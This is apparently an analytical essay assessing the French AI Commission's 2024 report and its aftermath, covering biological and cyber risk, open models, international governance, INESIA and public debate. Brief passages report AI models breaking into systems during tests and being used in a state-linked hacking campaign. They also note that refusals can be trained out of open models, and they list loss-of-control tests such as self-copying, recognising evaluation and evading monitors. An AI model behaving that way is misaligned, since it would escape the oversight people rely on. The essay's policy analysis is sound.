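Other researchers at RAND have since reached a more worrying conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that these could already guide a motivated user. They argue that earlier assessments relied too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only at the laboratory bench, and that models can put much of that skill into words. However, conversations that show what a model can explain are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the explanation.

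Trials with beginners have had mixed results. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that people without expertise were several times more likely to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory task with an AI model than with the internet alone. But in February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. It found that 5.2% of those with a model completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, though the group with a model did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's best.

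The laboratories have become more cautious. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent two months later. By August 2026, Anthropic was withholding its most capable model's research-biology abilities from general users, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

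Outside the companies, opinion has moved in the same direction. After a workshop alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reported that the leading models' capabilities in biology were poorly understood. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) is more definite, saying that language models offer "meaningful technical guidance". In *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues collected workshop proposals for turning growing concern into practical measures.

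RAND's report of August 2026, which Axios summarised, called the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, which gives some support to the Commission's calm. But she also said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, and the report recommends nine measures, from restricting materials to catching misuse early. The comparison with an online search is out of date. A biological attack would probably not end humanity, but it is one of the clearest ways AI could contribute to millions of deaths, and the Commission gave it two sentences, on pages 30 and 57.

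### Would AI favour attackers in cybersecurity?

The Commission compared cybercriminals who use generative AI to the robbers who first escaped by car a century ago. Police forces bought cars too, and the Commission expected defenders to catch up in the same way. It saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently favour criminals, provided that defenders adopted it too, but it cited no study to support this view.

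Attackers have adopted AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, partly because the model sometimes invented results. Defenders have also made progress. In August 2025, the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them.

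In 2026 models became better at hacking, as Mensch acknowledged to parliament, and some broke into real systems during tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The Commission's forecast has therefore not been proved wrong, but plenty of evidence now suggests that the balance might change.

Defenders have to repair every weakness, including those in old software that a hospital can't risk switching off, because an attacker needs to find only one. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, and one repair protects every customer who installs the update. In the long run this may favour defence. The dangerous period is before then, when criminals can already use the new models and most organisations have not yet repaired their systems.

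The Commission's proviso now matters more than its forecast. If the best defensive tools are foreign and a government does not trust them, as Mensch advised for the army's code, its defenders can't keep up as the Commission assumed. Dependence is therefore a security risk as well as an economic one, which may be a better argument for the Commission's fear of it than the example of Qing China.

### Open models

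Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open model. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission concluded that open models posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones (pages 56 to 58). This conclusion suited Meta and Mistral, the companies of two commission members.

The Commission found no evidence that open models were more dangerous for biology or cybersecurity. It acknowledged that they made disinformation cheaper and fake sexual images easier to create, but argued that restricting new models would not help because models with these abilities were already widespread online. People could also get around the safeguards on closed models. The Commission also argued that openness lets outsiders inspect a model and improve its security, allows small companies to compete, and saves energy because not everyone has to train a model from scratch.

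These are serious benefits, and Linux is a good example of open software that became secure because many people worked on it. But the section is inconsistent. The summary at the top of page 56 says openness brings the benefits "without causing specific risks", while the text further down says it increases the risk of malicious use.

The evidence on biology is also weaker than it looks, because the footnote leads back to the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, which did not compare open models with closed ones. Its results depended partly on a model refusing to answer, and someone can remove refusals from an open model with a little extra training. The study therefore cannot show that open models are as safe as closed ones.

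The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. When Anthropic discovered the hacking campaign of 2025, it banned the accounts and warned the victims, which it could do because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run an open model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen or stopped them. Users of open software want flaws repaired and will install the fix, but someone who has chosen a model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old version.

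The argument that the damage is already done can also justify every release in turn, since each new model is only slightly more capable than the last one in circulation. Many small steps can still add up to a model that nobody would have released at the start. One of the three models that Brent and McKelvey tested was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, four months after the Commission reported. If they are right about what it can do, no one can now withdraw that ability.

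The debate has since moved away from a choice between banning open models and allowing everything. In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them, because the evidence did not yet justify limits. DeepSeek then made national restrictions look less useful, since a ban in one country would not stop developers in another. Before releasing open models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had done more than most to promote openness, wrote that summer that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

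*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, found that removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data made open models much harder to turn to harmful uses afterwards. The method is promising for knowledge that few legitimate users need. It helps less with hacking, where attack and defence require nearly the same skills. A model can also still use a dangerous text if someone gives it one.

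Guerra made a broadly similar suggestion to Axios. She worries most about open biological tools and data, and would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the riskiest data. She accepts that most biological data should stay open because it saves lives. The Commission's section on openness covered only general-purpose models, not these specialised tools. Its case for openness remains strong for most models, but for the most capable ones it now needs evidence from tests of each model with the safeguards removed.

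### Recommendation algorithms

The Commission said little about the algorithms that choose what people see on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. It wrote in its executive summary that "social networks are undermining political systems", and it mentioned information bubbles on pages 53 and 64. But its diagram of risks omits these algorithms, and none of its 25 recommendations deals with them. This is odd, because the Commission counted targeted advertising and product recommendations among its everyday examples of AI.

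Some advocates of AI safety had been making this complaint for years. In their 2019 book *Le fabuleux chantier*, the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang and the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that YouTube's recommendation system was already an urgent safety problem. Such systems pursue a goal, such as keeping people watching, that differs from what users or societies want. They affect billions of people in ways their owners do not fully understand.

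There is evidence of harm, but it is uneven. In one large experiment during the 2020 American election, researchers replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months, and political polarisation barely changed. A smaller experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, found a larger effect. When researchers moved hostile political posts further down people's feeds for about ten days, participants felt around two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. In France, a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok's effects on children recommended in September 2025 that under-15s be barred from social media.

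The Commission may have thought Europe had already dealt with the matter. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems and to offer a version that does not rely on profiling. The Commission's mandate also came from excitement over generative AI. Still, the Commission discussed older kinds of AI at length when estimating effects on employment, and it proposed changes to another European law, the Digital Markets Act, to protect competition.

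The omission of recommendation algorithms weakens the most attractive defence of the Commission's priorities, that it put present harm ahead of possible future harm. These algorithms had by then influenced what billions of people read and watched for over a decade. If the Commission had started with present harm, it would have ranked them near the top, well above a decline that France had yet to experience.

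## What did the report propose for advanced AI, and what came of it?

The Commission considered human extinction hypothetical but still asked for vigilance, and two chapters near the end of the report explain what that would involve (pages 111 to 119 of the English version). In the first, the Commission proposed a world organisation and an international fund, and in the second, that France build up the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Existential risk comes up only once in these chapters, where the Commission wrote that talk of such risks had prevailed at the British summit of November 2023, and that France had also promoted AI's benefits.

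### A world organisation that nobody founded

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them involving France. It did not consider them governance, because they produced non-binding analyses, declarations and recommendations. It wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to set up a World AI Organization by treaty, starting at the summit France was due to host.

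States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats in a general assembly. The other half would go to individuals from four colleges, representing research, private bodies that serve the public interest, companies, and territories. An executive of at most ten people would run the organisation. The Commission rejected a purely intergovernmental body because private companies do so much of AI development, and a purely private one because only states can conclude and apply treaties.

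The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for audits of them. It would also review what is known about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit. A separate and largely autonomous body of trusted individuals and technical experts could write the standards.

States would pay half the costs and non-state members the other half. Companies would probably pay most of the non-state half, because universities, charities and local governments have little money for this. But companies would hold only an eighth of the seats if the colleges were equal in size. Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may go easy on them. The autonomous standards body would reduce that danger if it had a guaranteed budget.

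A more serious problem is that a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Most of the leading models of 2024 were American, and the United States might not have joined the coalition. Members could still have banned the sale of models that failed an audit, which would have given them some influence over American developers. But a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, and the Commission proposed no inspectors, penalties or power to halt a training run. The organisation might have spotted a growing danger through its scientific reviews, but it would have had to rely on governments to act.

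France and India co-chaired the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bouverot, who supported the proposal, organised the summit as the president's special envoy. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, representatives of more than 100 countries attended and about 60 countries adopted the main declaration. The United States and Britain did not adopt it. The co-chairs issued a separate statement on international governance, and various groups of participants adopted texts on public-interest AI, sustainability, work and weapons. None of these texts founded a world organisation or set binding standards.

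Bouverot could hardly have changed this outcome. No treaty on advanced AI would achieve much without the United States, and its vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason for not signing, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

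Other bodies have since taken on parts of the organisation's job. The *International AI Safety Report* already provides an IPCC-like review of the science, and in August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to do similar work. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. However, no world body can yet impose standards on the developers of advanced AI.

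### From the international fund to Current AI

The Commission's second international proposal was a fund of about €500 million a year to pay for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovations in areas such as health and the environment. It kept the fund separate from the world organisation so that the people who set the rules would not also hand out grants. The Commission budgeted €300 million over five years for all of France's diplomatic work on AI governance. Even if all of that had gone to the fund, it would have covered only 12% of the fund's cost over that period, so France would have needed other donors for most of the money.

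The proposed fund came closer to being created than the proposed organisation. At the Paris summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million in initial commitments from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Google. The founders aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, almost exactly the amount the Commission had suggested. It probably helped that Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, led the summit's work on public-interest AI.

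The initial commitments were 16% of the target. The Cour des comptes described Current AI's focus as data, openness and accountability. In November 2025, it still listed the foundation among the summit promises that France needed to make concrete. Current AI's work could help with safety indirectly, since outside researchers can examine open systems more easily. But neither the Commission's fund nor Current AI reserved money for research on keeping control of advanced systems.

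### What would French evaluators test?

The report's chapter on evaluation describes familiar failures of AI systems rather than new dangers from advanced ones. Its examples are systems that invent facts, give sexist answers, reveal confidential training data, produce sexual images of children and threaten their users. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wanted AI systems tested for reliability, security, social bias and environmental impact, using shared standards. Experts would have to agree, for example, on what counts as reliable AI in medicine or unbiased AI in recruitment.

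These tests would protect people from real harm, but evaluators would learn little from them about loss of control. To assess that risk, they have to check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, work for days without help, recognise when it is being tested, or get around the people monitoring it. The Commission proposed no such tests, although outside researchers had already checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own before OpenAI released it in March 2023.

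The part of the chapter most relevant to such dangers is about red teaming, in which independent testers try to make a system misbehave. The Commission called it very promising but noted that experts did not yet agree on what an effective and exhaustive exercise would involve. It expected evaluation methods to improve through repeated attempts, as they had in cybersecurity. It also wanted better ways to detect cyberattacks, including attacks by AI models. The chapter did not call for tests for loss of control, though evaluators who followed its advice could have gone on to develop them.

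The Commission wanted both public and private organisations to do the testing. Companies would test their own products, independent bodies would check the riskier ones, and a public authority that knew the market would supervise each sector. The Commission said an X-ray machine with AI in it should meet the same safety requirements as any other X-ray machine. The authorities would share a pool of technical experts. The Commission explicitly rejected a single French "AI Safety Office", which it thought would make the system less resilient and keep the sector authorities from building their own skills.

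Regulating AI by sector works well for medical devices and recruitment software. It is much less suitable for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector until somebody builds a product with it. Under the Commission's plan, no French authority would have been responsible for examining such a model before then.

### INESIA

Less than a year after the report, the government created something fairly close to a safety office. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) began work on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It brings together four public bodies:

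- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) direct it. In *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, Inria says it had already been working on these subjects with the other three bodies for more than a year.

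INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so the government could set it up quickly and draw on experts it already employed, some of whom work on national security. For the same reason, INESIA cannot hire staff, sign a contract with an AI company or order one to hand over a model. It depends on the people and computers its four members choose to lend.

INESIA's funding was also delayed. The government planned €36 million for work on model evaluation and security, more than twice the €15 million the Commission had requested for its evaluation proposal. The Cour des comptes found that, as of 30 June 2025, the government had not committed or paid any of this money or chosen an agency to manage it. INESIA's budget line was one of seven in a €221 million programme for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI. The state had fully committed the money for the other six, including European facilities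 where developers can test AI for health care, farming, cities and factories.

The comparison is a little unfair, because INESIA was only five months old and the government had announced the other projects between 2021 and 2023. Some of those projects had waited about 20 months for their first money. But in 2023 Britain had put £100 million into its own team for testing advanced models, and models were improving quickly while France organised its funding.

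In 2025 France, through INESIA, joined other members of the international network of AI safety institutes in two joint testing exercises. One compared how well the safeguards of language models worked in different languages. The other tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. The second was closer to what the Commission's call for vigilance required, because it tested what AI systems do when they can act. The institutes ran both exercises mainly to improve their methods, so the results provide little evidence of how safe any particular model is.

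LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the CNRS's information service, reports that Inria had launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026, almost 20 months after INESIA's launch. Since Inria belongs to INESIA, the programme may use part of the €36 million, but the notice does not mention INESIA. France began to fund this research on a significant scale only after AI agents had started breaking into real systems.

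### Who could stop a dangerous system?

INESIA can warn the government about a model but cannot ban it. The European Union's AI Act divides the legal powers between national authorities and the European AI Office. National authorities can take a dangerous AI product off the market. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, fine developers, and restrict or recall models. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

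A European regulator can therefore act on one of the dangers the Commission called hypothetical. It has the most power over models that companies offer in Europe, and much less over a system that a Californian laboratory uses only for its own research, even though such a system could escape human control. No French institution could fill this gap, and a world organisation could have done so only if the United States had joined and accepted inspections.

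France has largely followed the Commission's design for national powers. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report for the French Senate (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), describes the government's plan to have each existing authority oversee the AI systems closest to its field. The data protection authority (Cnil), the broadcasting regulator (Arcom) and the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) would share responsibility for prohibited uses. The frequencies agency would check AI in radio equipment. ANSSI and PEReN would supply the shared technical experts, much as the Commission had recommended.

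The arrangement's complexity left the two senators "perplexed". It also had no legal basis yet. The AI Act had required countries to name their authorities by August 2025, but the French bill passed its first reading in the Senate only in February 2026, and the National Assembly had still not examined it in late April. In an opinion on the 2026 budget, the Senate warned that limited resources, especially at Cnil and Arcom, might hamper regulation. The Commission hoped that sector authorities would build expertise, but they need enough staff to do so.

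### The official audits

The delays at INESIA were part of a wider problem. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on its national AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, about a third less than it had first announced, and by mid-2025 it had used only 35% of it. The Cour des comptes was positive about French AI research and the Paris summit but found that the strategy had too many people in charge and too little coordination. It recommended a secretariat-general for AI that would report directly to the prime minister.

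The auditors also reported that the state did not adopt one of the Commission's largest economic proposals, which was to redirect household savings towards innovation and create a €10 billion investment fund. Instead, the public investment bank Bpifrance is to put the same amount into AI by 2029, almost 280 times INESIA's planned budget. The two sums serve different purposes, since an investor hopes to get the money back and testing a model costs far less than building a company. Even so, the government found a way to match the Commission's investment target while the much smaller sum for evaluation still had no agency to manage it.

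The Commission had counted on regular reviews to correct its mistakes, but according to the Cour des comptes, the state started the third phase of its strategy in February 2025 without thoroughly evaluating the first two. The national coordinator for AI, who was responsible for noticing when the strategy needed to change, left in July 2025, and Michallet and Garnier found that nobody replaced him until March 2026.

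## How did commentators in France and abroad answer?

The first responses were mostly about work, training and money. The CFDT, a union whose managers' branch had a seat on the Commission, published a statement on the day of the report, Luc Mathieu's *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables* (2024). Mathieu welcomed the advice to train all workers and to manage digital change through talks between employers and staff. His union wanted employees to help develop and test uses of AI, so that companies would choose good tools and reduce the risks. The employers' federation Medef discussed the report on the morning of 26 March and noted how much investment it recommended, according to OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record of a parliamentary hearing held that day.

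The CGT, a more combative union, was much less enthusiastic. It gave its view before the Paris summit at the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), an assembly of unions, employers and associations that advises the government. The CGT said that members preparing the assembly's text on AI had called strongly for a moratorium. It complained that the final version was shaped too much by a wish to show citizens' backing for a summit inspired by the "rapport Aghion". It also disliked the idea of a World AI Organization and wanted the International Labour Organization to set a standard for AI at work. This preference suggests the CGT was thinking of working conditions rather than loss of control, although a moratorium is close to what the pause letter had asked for.

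### The parliamentary hearing

The hearing on 26 March lasted 95 minutes, and nobody raised extinction or loss of control. OPECST, parliament's office for science and technology, held it jointly with the Senate's foresight delegation. Eleven deputies and senators asked about subjects including public investment, the French language, rural health care, deepfakes, water use and the chip industry.

The opening speakers had already narrowed the subject. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the office, wanted the public to learn about AI so that there would be less science fiction and more action. He said some people imagined mass unemployment and the replacement of humans, while others imagined a miracle cure for weak growth. Aghion then described the fear of AI as a fear that jobs would be lost and that power and wealth would be concentrated in a few hands.

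A few exchanges came close to the question of control. Senator Sonia de La Provôté cited a National Academy of Medicine report on human supervision of AI in health care, and said the Commission seemed to treat this kind of protection as a brake. Bouverot answered mostly about data. She proposed that researchers no longer need permission to use health data, and that regulators check their work afterwards. This may be good policy for research, but it doesn't settle who should supervise a diagnostic system in a hospital. Another senator, Sylvie Vermeillet, asked whether AI might develop at the expense of human intelligence. Aghion came closest to answering when he said AI would take over tedious tasks and leave people more time for creative ones.

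Aghion also told the members that AI can improve itself. He meant this as good news for research and growth, and no one asked whether people could keep control of such a system. Bouverot stressed how fast AI was spreading, saying that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days, compared with two and a half months for Instagram. She saw this speed as a reason to invest quickly.

She argued that people had noticed some of the dangers of social networks too late, and should study the risks of AI early enough to control them. This argument would have strengthened the Commission's report. She was thinking of societal and environmental risks, but the lesson applies even more strongly to irreparable harm. Social networks are also a better precedent for advanced AI than the railways.

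The members' silence on extinction is weak evidence of what they believed, because they had a 25-point plan to discuss and most of them asked about matters that their committees or voters cared about. The silence mainly meant that the co-chairs never had to defend the passage. When Senator Ghislaine Senée asked about the environment, Bouverot said the Commission regretted not having treated the subject better, and Aghion thought it probably deserved its own report. A question about loss of control might have led to a similar admission, or to a better argument than the one in the report.

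Bouverot also asked whether the Commission could follow up on its recommendations, perhaps every six months, which would have given critics a body to address. Christine Lavarde, who chaired the foresight delegation, replied only that the Commission was free to take an interest in what became of its report.

### The organised critics

Two groups concerned with AI safety published critiques. CeSIA's short note argued mainly that the Commission had failed to anticipate more autonomous systems. Pause IA's counter-expertise was much longer. Volunteers led by Maxime Fournes spent about 400 hours on it, and 14 experts and five organisations supported the result.

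The word "counter-expertise" has a history in France. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, citizens who distrusted the official account of the fallout founded their own laboratory, CRIIRAD, to measure radioactivity. Pause IA could not make a similarly decisive measurement, because no instrument measures extinction risk, but it could check the Commission's sources and reasoning, point out what was missing, and ask who had taken part in its discussions.

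Four hundred hours is a lot for a volunteer effort but little compared with the official inquiry. If the Commission's 23 plenary sessions lasted only two hours each, its fifteen members spent a combined 690 hours in them, not counting the hearings or the rapporteurs' work. The volunteers therefore had little chance of matching the Commission on chips, health data or vocational training. But they could easily have done more work on extinction, to which the Commission devoted a few sentences.

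The support of 14 experts shows that the criticism was not confined to activists. It is weaker evidence that every claim in the document is right, since people often support a long text because they share its main concern. The Commission's members gave only "general approval" to their own report. Pause IA exists to campaign for a pause, so it is likely to choose evidence that favours one. That is a reason to check its claims rather than ignore them, and the same applies to the companies represented on the Commission.

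The Institut Montaigne, a think tank funded by companies, shared one of the critics' practical concerns. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for a French authority whose main job would be to rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, and to help companies manage those risks. Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced safety institutes at the end of 2023, and the think tank considered France late. It wanted an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step.

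The Commission also wanted evaluation, but it rejected a single safety office. The Institut Montaigne's position makes it harder to claim that only people who fear extinction want such an office. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks has its own reasons to want a competent public body to test the model its product is built on.

### The 68% and the AI cafés

Pause IA also objected on democratic grounds. The Commission reported that 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, then proposed "AI cafés" and training. Pause IA saw this as treating a political preference as a lack of education.

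The complaint has some merit. At the March hearing, Aghion described the cafés and debates as ways to raise public awareness, and Bouverot wanted to familiarise citizens with the risks of AI from nursery school onwards. Neither suggested that the public might change the Commission's mind. The Commission had consulted people through the Agora app, but consulting them is different from letting them choose between a pause and a plan to speed up.

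A government can reasonably decline to act on such a poll, but it should then explain why the majority is wrong. Most respondents have probably never considered which training runs a pause would cover, who would enforce it, or what France could do if American companies carried on. Some may support a pause because they are worried about their jobs, their children's homework or a fake video. When the French parliament abolished the death penalty in 1981, surveys showed that most people wanted to keep it, and the justice minister, Robert Badinter, explained at length to parliament why they were wrong. No later parliament has restored the death penalty.

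Later polling suggests the public's caution has lasted. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay survey in which 8% of respondents wanted faster AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Safety, rights and ethics were the top priority for 62%, and performance and innovation for 21%. Nearly eight in ten favoured international agreements. According to CeSIA, distrust of a race for raw power crosses party lines.

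The two surveys asked different questions, so the drop from 68% to 42% does not show that people have become less worried. People who wanted a slight slowdown might accept a pause if it were the only cautious answer, but choose something milder when they could. CeSIA commissioned its survey and has a stake in the subject. The 62% also covers several concerns, since someone worried about privacy would give the same answer as someone worried about human survival. The 8% is probably the most reliable result. The Commission's central message was that France must invest much more and move faster, which very few people seem to want.

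AI cafés might still be useful. People who try a chatbot and see it invent a court case will understand its limits better than they would from a lecture, and a good debate can change the minds of experts as well as citizens. But a café has no influence on the budget. France had a similar problem in 2009 and 2010, when opponents disrupted several meetings of a state-organised national debate on nanotechnology because they believed the government had already made its decisions and only wanted the public to accept them.

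The CESE's convention on the end of life, which finished in April 2023, offered a better model. It brought together 184 people chosen by lot, who heard witnesses on both sides for several months and then voted on recommendations. A similar convention on AI could have shown whether people still support a pause after hearing what it would involve, and the result might have weakened the case of either Pause IA or the Commission.

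### Parliament's science office

Eight months after the hearing, OPECST published its own study of AI, which largely agreed with the Commission on extinction risk. The study was the closest France had to a cross-party view of AI. The office had appointed four rapporteurs from different parties, ranging from the Socialists to the far-right Rassemblement National, but only three signed the study because Huguette Tiegna lost her seat in the 2024 election.

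Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), in *ChatGPT, et après ?*, open their summary with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto*, with AI as the spectre haunting the world. They write that AI feeds "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) and excessive expectations, and partly blame science fiction for both. They give existential risk one paragraph, after one on cyberattacks. They call AI that surpasses human abilities an uncertain hypothesis and describe the scaling laws, on which many forecasts rely, as scientifically fragile. They then cite Elon Musk as an example of those who are afraid, and Yann LeCun as an example of those who think present AI is far from dangerous because it lacks common sense and real autonomy.

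The summary uses Musk, a billionaire, to represent the worried side and a scientist to represent the other, which is unfair to the worried side. It mentions that the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry both went to AI researchers, but not that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the physics prize, and Demis Hassabis, who shared the chemistry prize, had signed the extinction statement. It also omits Yoshua Bengio's prediction to the rapporteurs that human-level AI might come very soon.

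Corinne Narassiguin took the association further when the office discussed the study on 28 November. OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024) records her saying that people who fear an existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, such as Musk's idea of merging people with machines to keep up with AI. She found this disturbing because it seemed to deny human nature. Musk does support such a merger, but the pause letter called for audits, regulators and a six-month halt, and a person can oppose both brain implants and uncontrolled AI. Disliking a proposed solution also doesn't show that the risk isn't real.

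The rapporteurs' doubts about scaling were more reasonable. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped. A parliamentarian who had heard LeCun predict a slowdown could easily have thought it had begun. These doubts look weaker now, given how far AI progressed over the next two years.

The rapporteurs say the main innovation of 2024 was systems that carry out a series of actions and adapt as they go, and they think AI will probably become the "backbone" that controls computers and connects other software. Yet the study's paragraph on existential risk does not address LeCun's remark about AI's lack of autonomy. If companies are building autonomy on purpose, its absence today is only temporarily reassuring, a point the Commission had also missed.

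Patrick Chaize, introducing the study, quoted Marie Curie's advice that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. It was an odd choice, because Curie handled radium for years with little protection and died of a blood disease that radiation probably caused. Had she understood the danger better, she would have feared radium more, or at least protected herself better.

Pierre Henriet, the office's vice-chair, came closest to the safety researchers' concern. He noted that there had been a technological revolution in the six years since the mathematician Cédric Villani's report on AI, and thought another was possible in the next six. He warned against technological fanaticism and said that AI was developing without people mastering it. He did not mention extinction, but the possibility of another revolution is a good reason not to judge the risk by the models available at the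 time.

Sabatou and colleagues were more sceptical of the Commission's budget than of its views on danger, and thought the state was unlikely to find €27 billion. They suggested starting with Confiance.ai, a programme that cost €3.75 million a year and helped companies in energy, defence, transport and industry to use AI they could trust, until it ended in 2024. They also wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance because they considered it the only fully legitimate body, whereas the Commission wanted a coalition of willing countries to found a new organisation. The UN includes both the United States and China, but tends to move slowly when they disagree.

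Their first proposal for the Paris summit was to drop an approach "exclusively" focused on risk. They wanted education and digital sovereignty on the agenda alongside work, culture, trust and governance. Taken literally, this would still leave room for safety, though a summit lasts only a few days and every added subject takes time from the others.

The office's focus had changed little by its 2025–2026 session. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, a hearing on new developments in AI opened with the remark that progress was sometimes dizzying. The harms mentioned at the start were to jobs, the environment and copyright.

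### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some French researchers objected to extinction talk more strongly than the Commission did. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, argued in his 2017 book *Le mythe de la Singularité* that forecasts of runaway machine intelligence project past trends into the future without good reason and resemble a religious story more than a scientific theory. He compared technology companies that warn about AI while building it to firefighters who start fires. He also thought the story distracted from those companies' ambition to take over functions that belong to states.

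The sociologist Antonio Casilli started with working conditions. In *En attendant les robots* (2019), he described the people who label images, correct transcripts and moderate content so that AI systems can appear autonomous. He and his colleagues later traced this work from French start-ups to Madagascar, where some workers earned little more than €100 a month. If AI depends on this much hidden human labour, talk of machines that no longer need people can make these workers even less visible.

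Researchers abroad had made similar criticisms of the pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose work the letter cites, replied within days that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to hold companies responsible for the systems being built now. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial calling for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

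These arguments combine a claim about what AI is likely to become with a claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. If Ganascia is right that the feared systems are unlikely to exist, the distraction argument is hardly needed. Casilli's evidence about Madagascar would matter just as much if extinction risk were 10%. The distraction argument needs evidence that people who hear about extinction risk care less about present harm, or that governments do less about it.

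Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the first of these possibilities in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about catastrophic AI risk, present harm or AI's benefits, and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harm. Participants remained more concerned about present harm overall.

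This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim. It applies less to ministries, where a fixed staff and a limited budget may have to cover both subjects. In the last weeks of negotiating the EU AI Act, for example, the dispute over general-purpose models took up time that legislators could have spent on police use of facial recognition, though they still passed rules on both. A law that makes companies test their models and accept liability can also reduce both kinds of harm.

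Gebru and Casilli's objection only partly supports the Commission. They want governments to limit the power of AI companies and protect the people who work for them, and were not asking France to spend more to compete in the same industry. Someone can agree with them that extinction talk is overblown and still find the Commission's enthusiasm for growth misplaced.

### Little comment from abroad

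Few people outside France seem to have replied to the Commission's passage on extinction. The most direct criticism in English, *Introduction to French AI Policy*, came from someone working with the French government, so it hardly counts as a foreign reaction. The Commission delivered its report on 13 March 2024, the same day the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which was a much larger story for anyone writing about European AI policy. Foreigners also tend to be less interested in another country's national strategy than in laws they may have to obey.

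Foreign commentators responded more clearly once the French government organised a summit with priorities similar to the report's. After the Paris meeting in February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about security risks, given how fast AI was advancing. J. D. Vance complained instead that governments were too worried about safety. Both were judging the summit rather than the report, and Amodei's company sells the technology he was warning about. Still, their responses show that the French position was in the middle, more relaxed than safety researchers wanted but more favourable to regulation than that of the new American government.

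### Other official reports of 2024

Pause IA compared the Commission's report with other official documents. The comparison is useful because governments had roughly the same evidence. It reflects badly on the Commission, but less than a reader might expect, because other official bodies were also sceptical.

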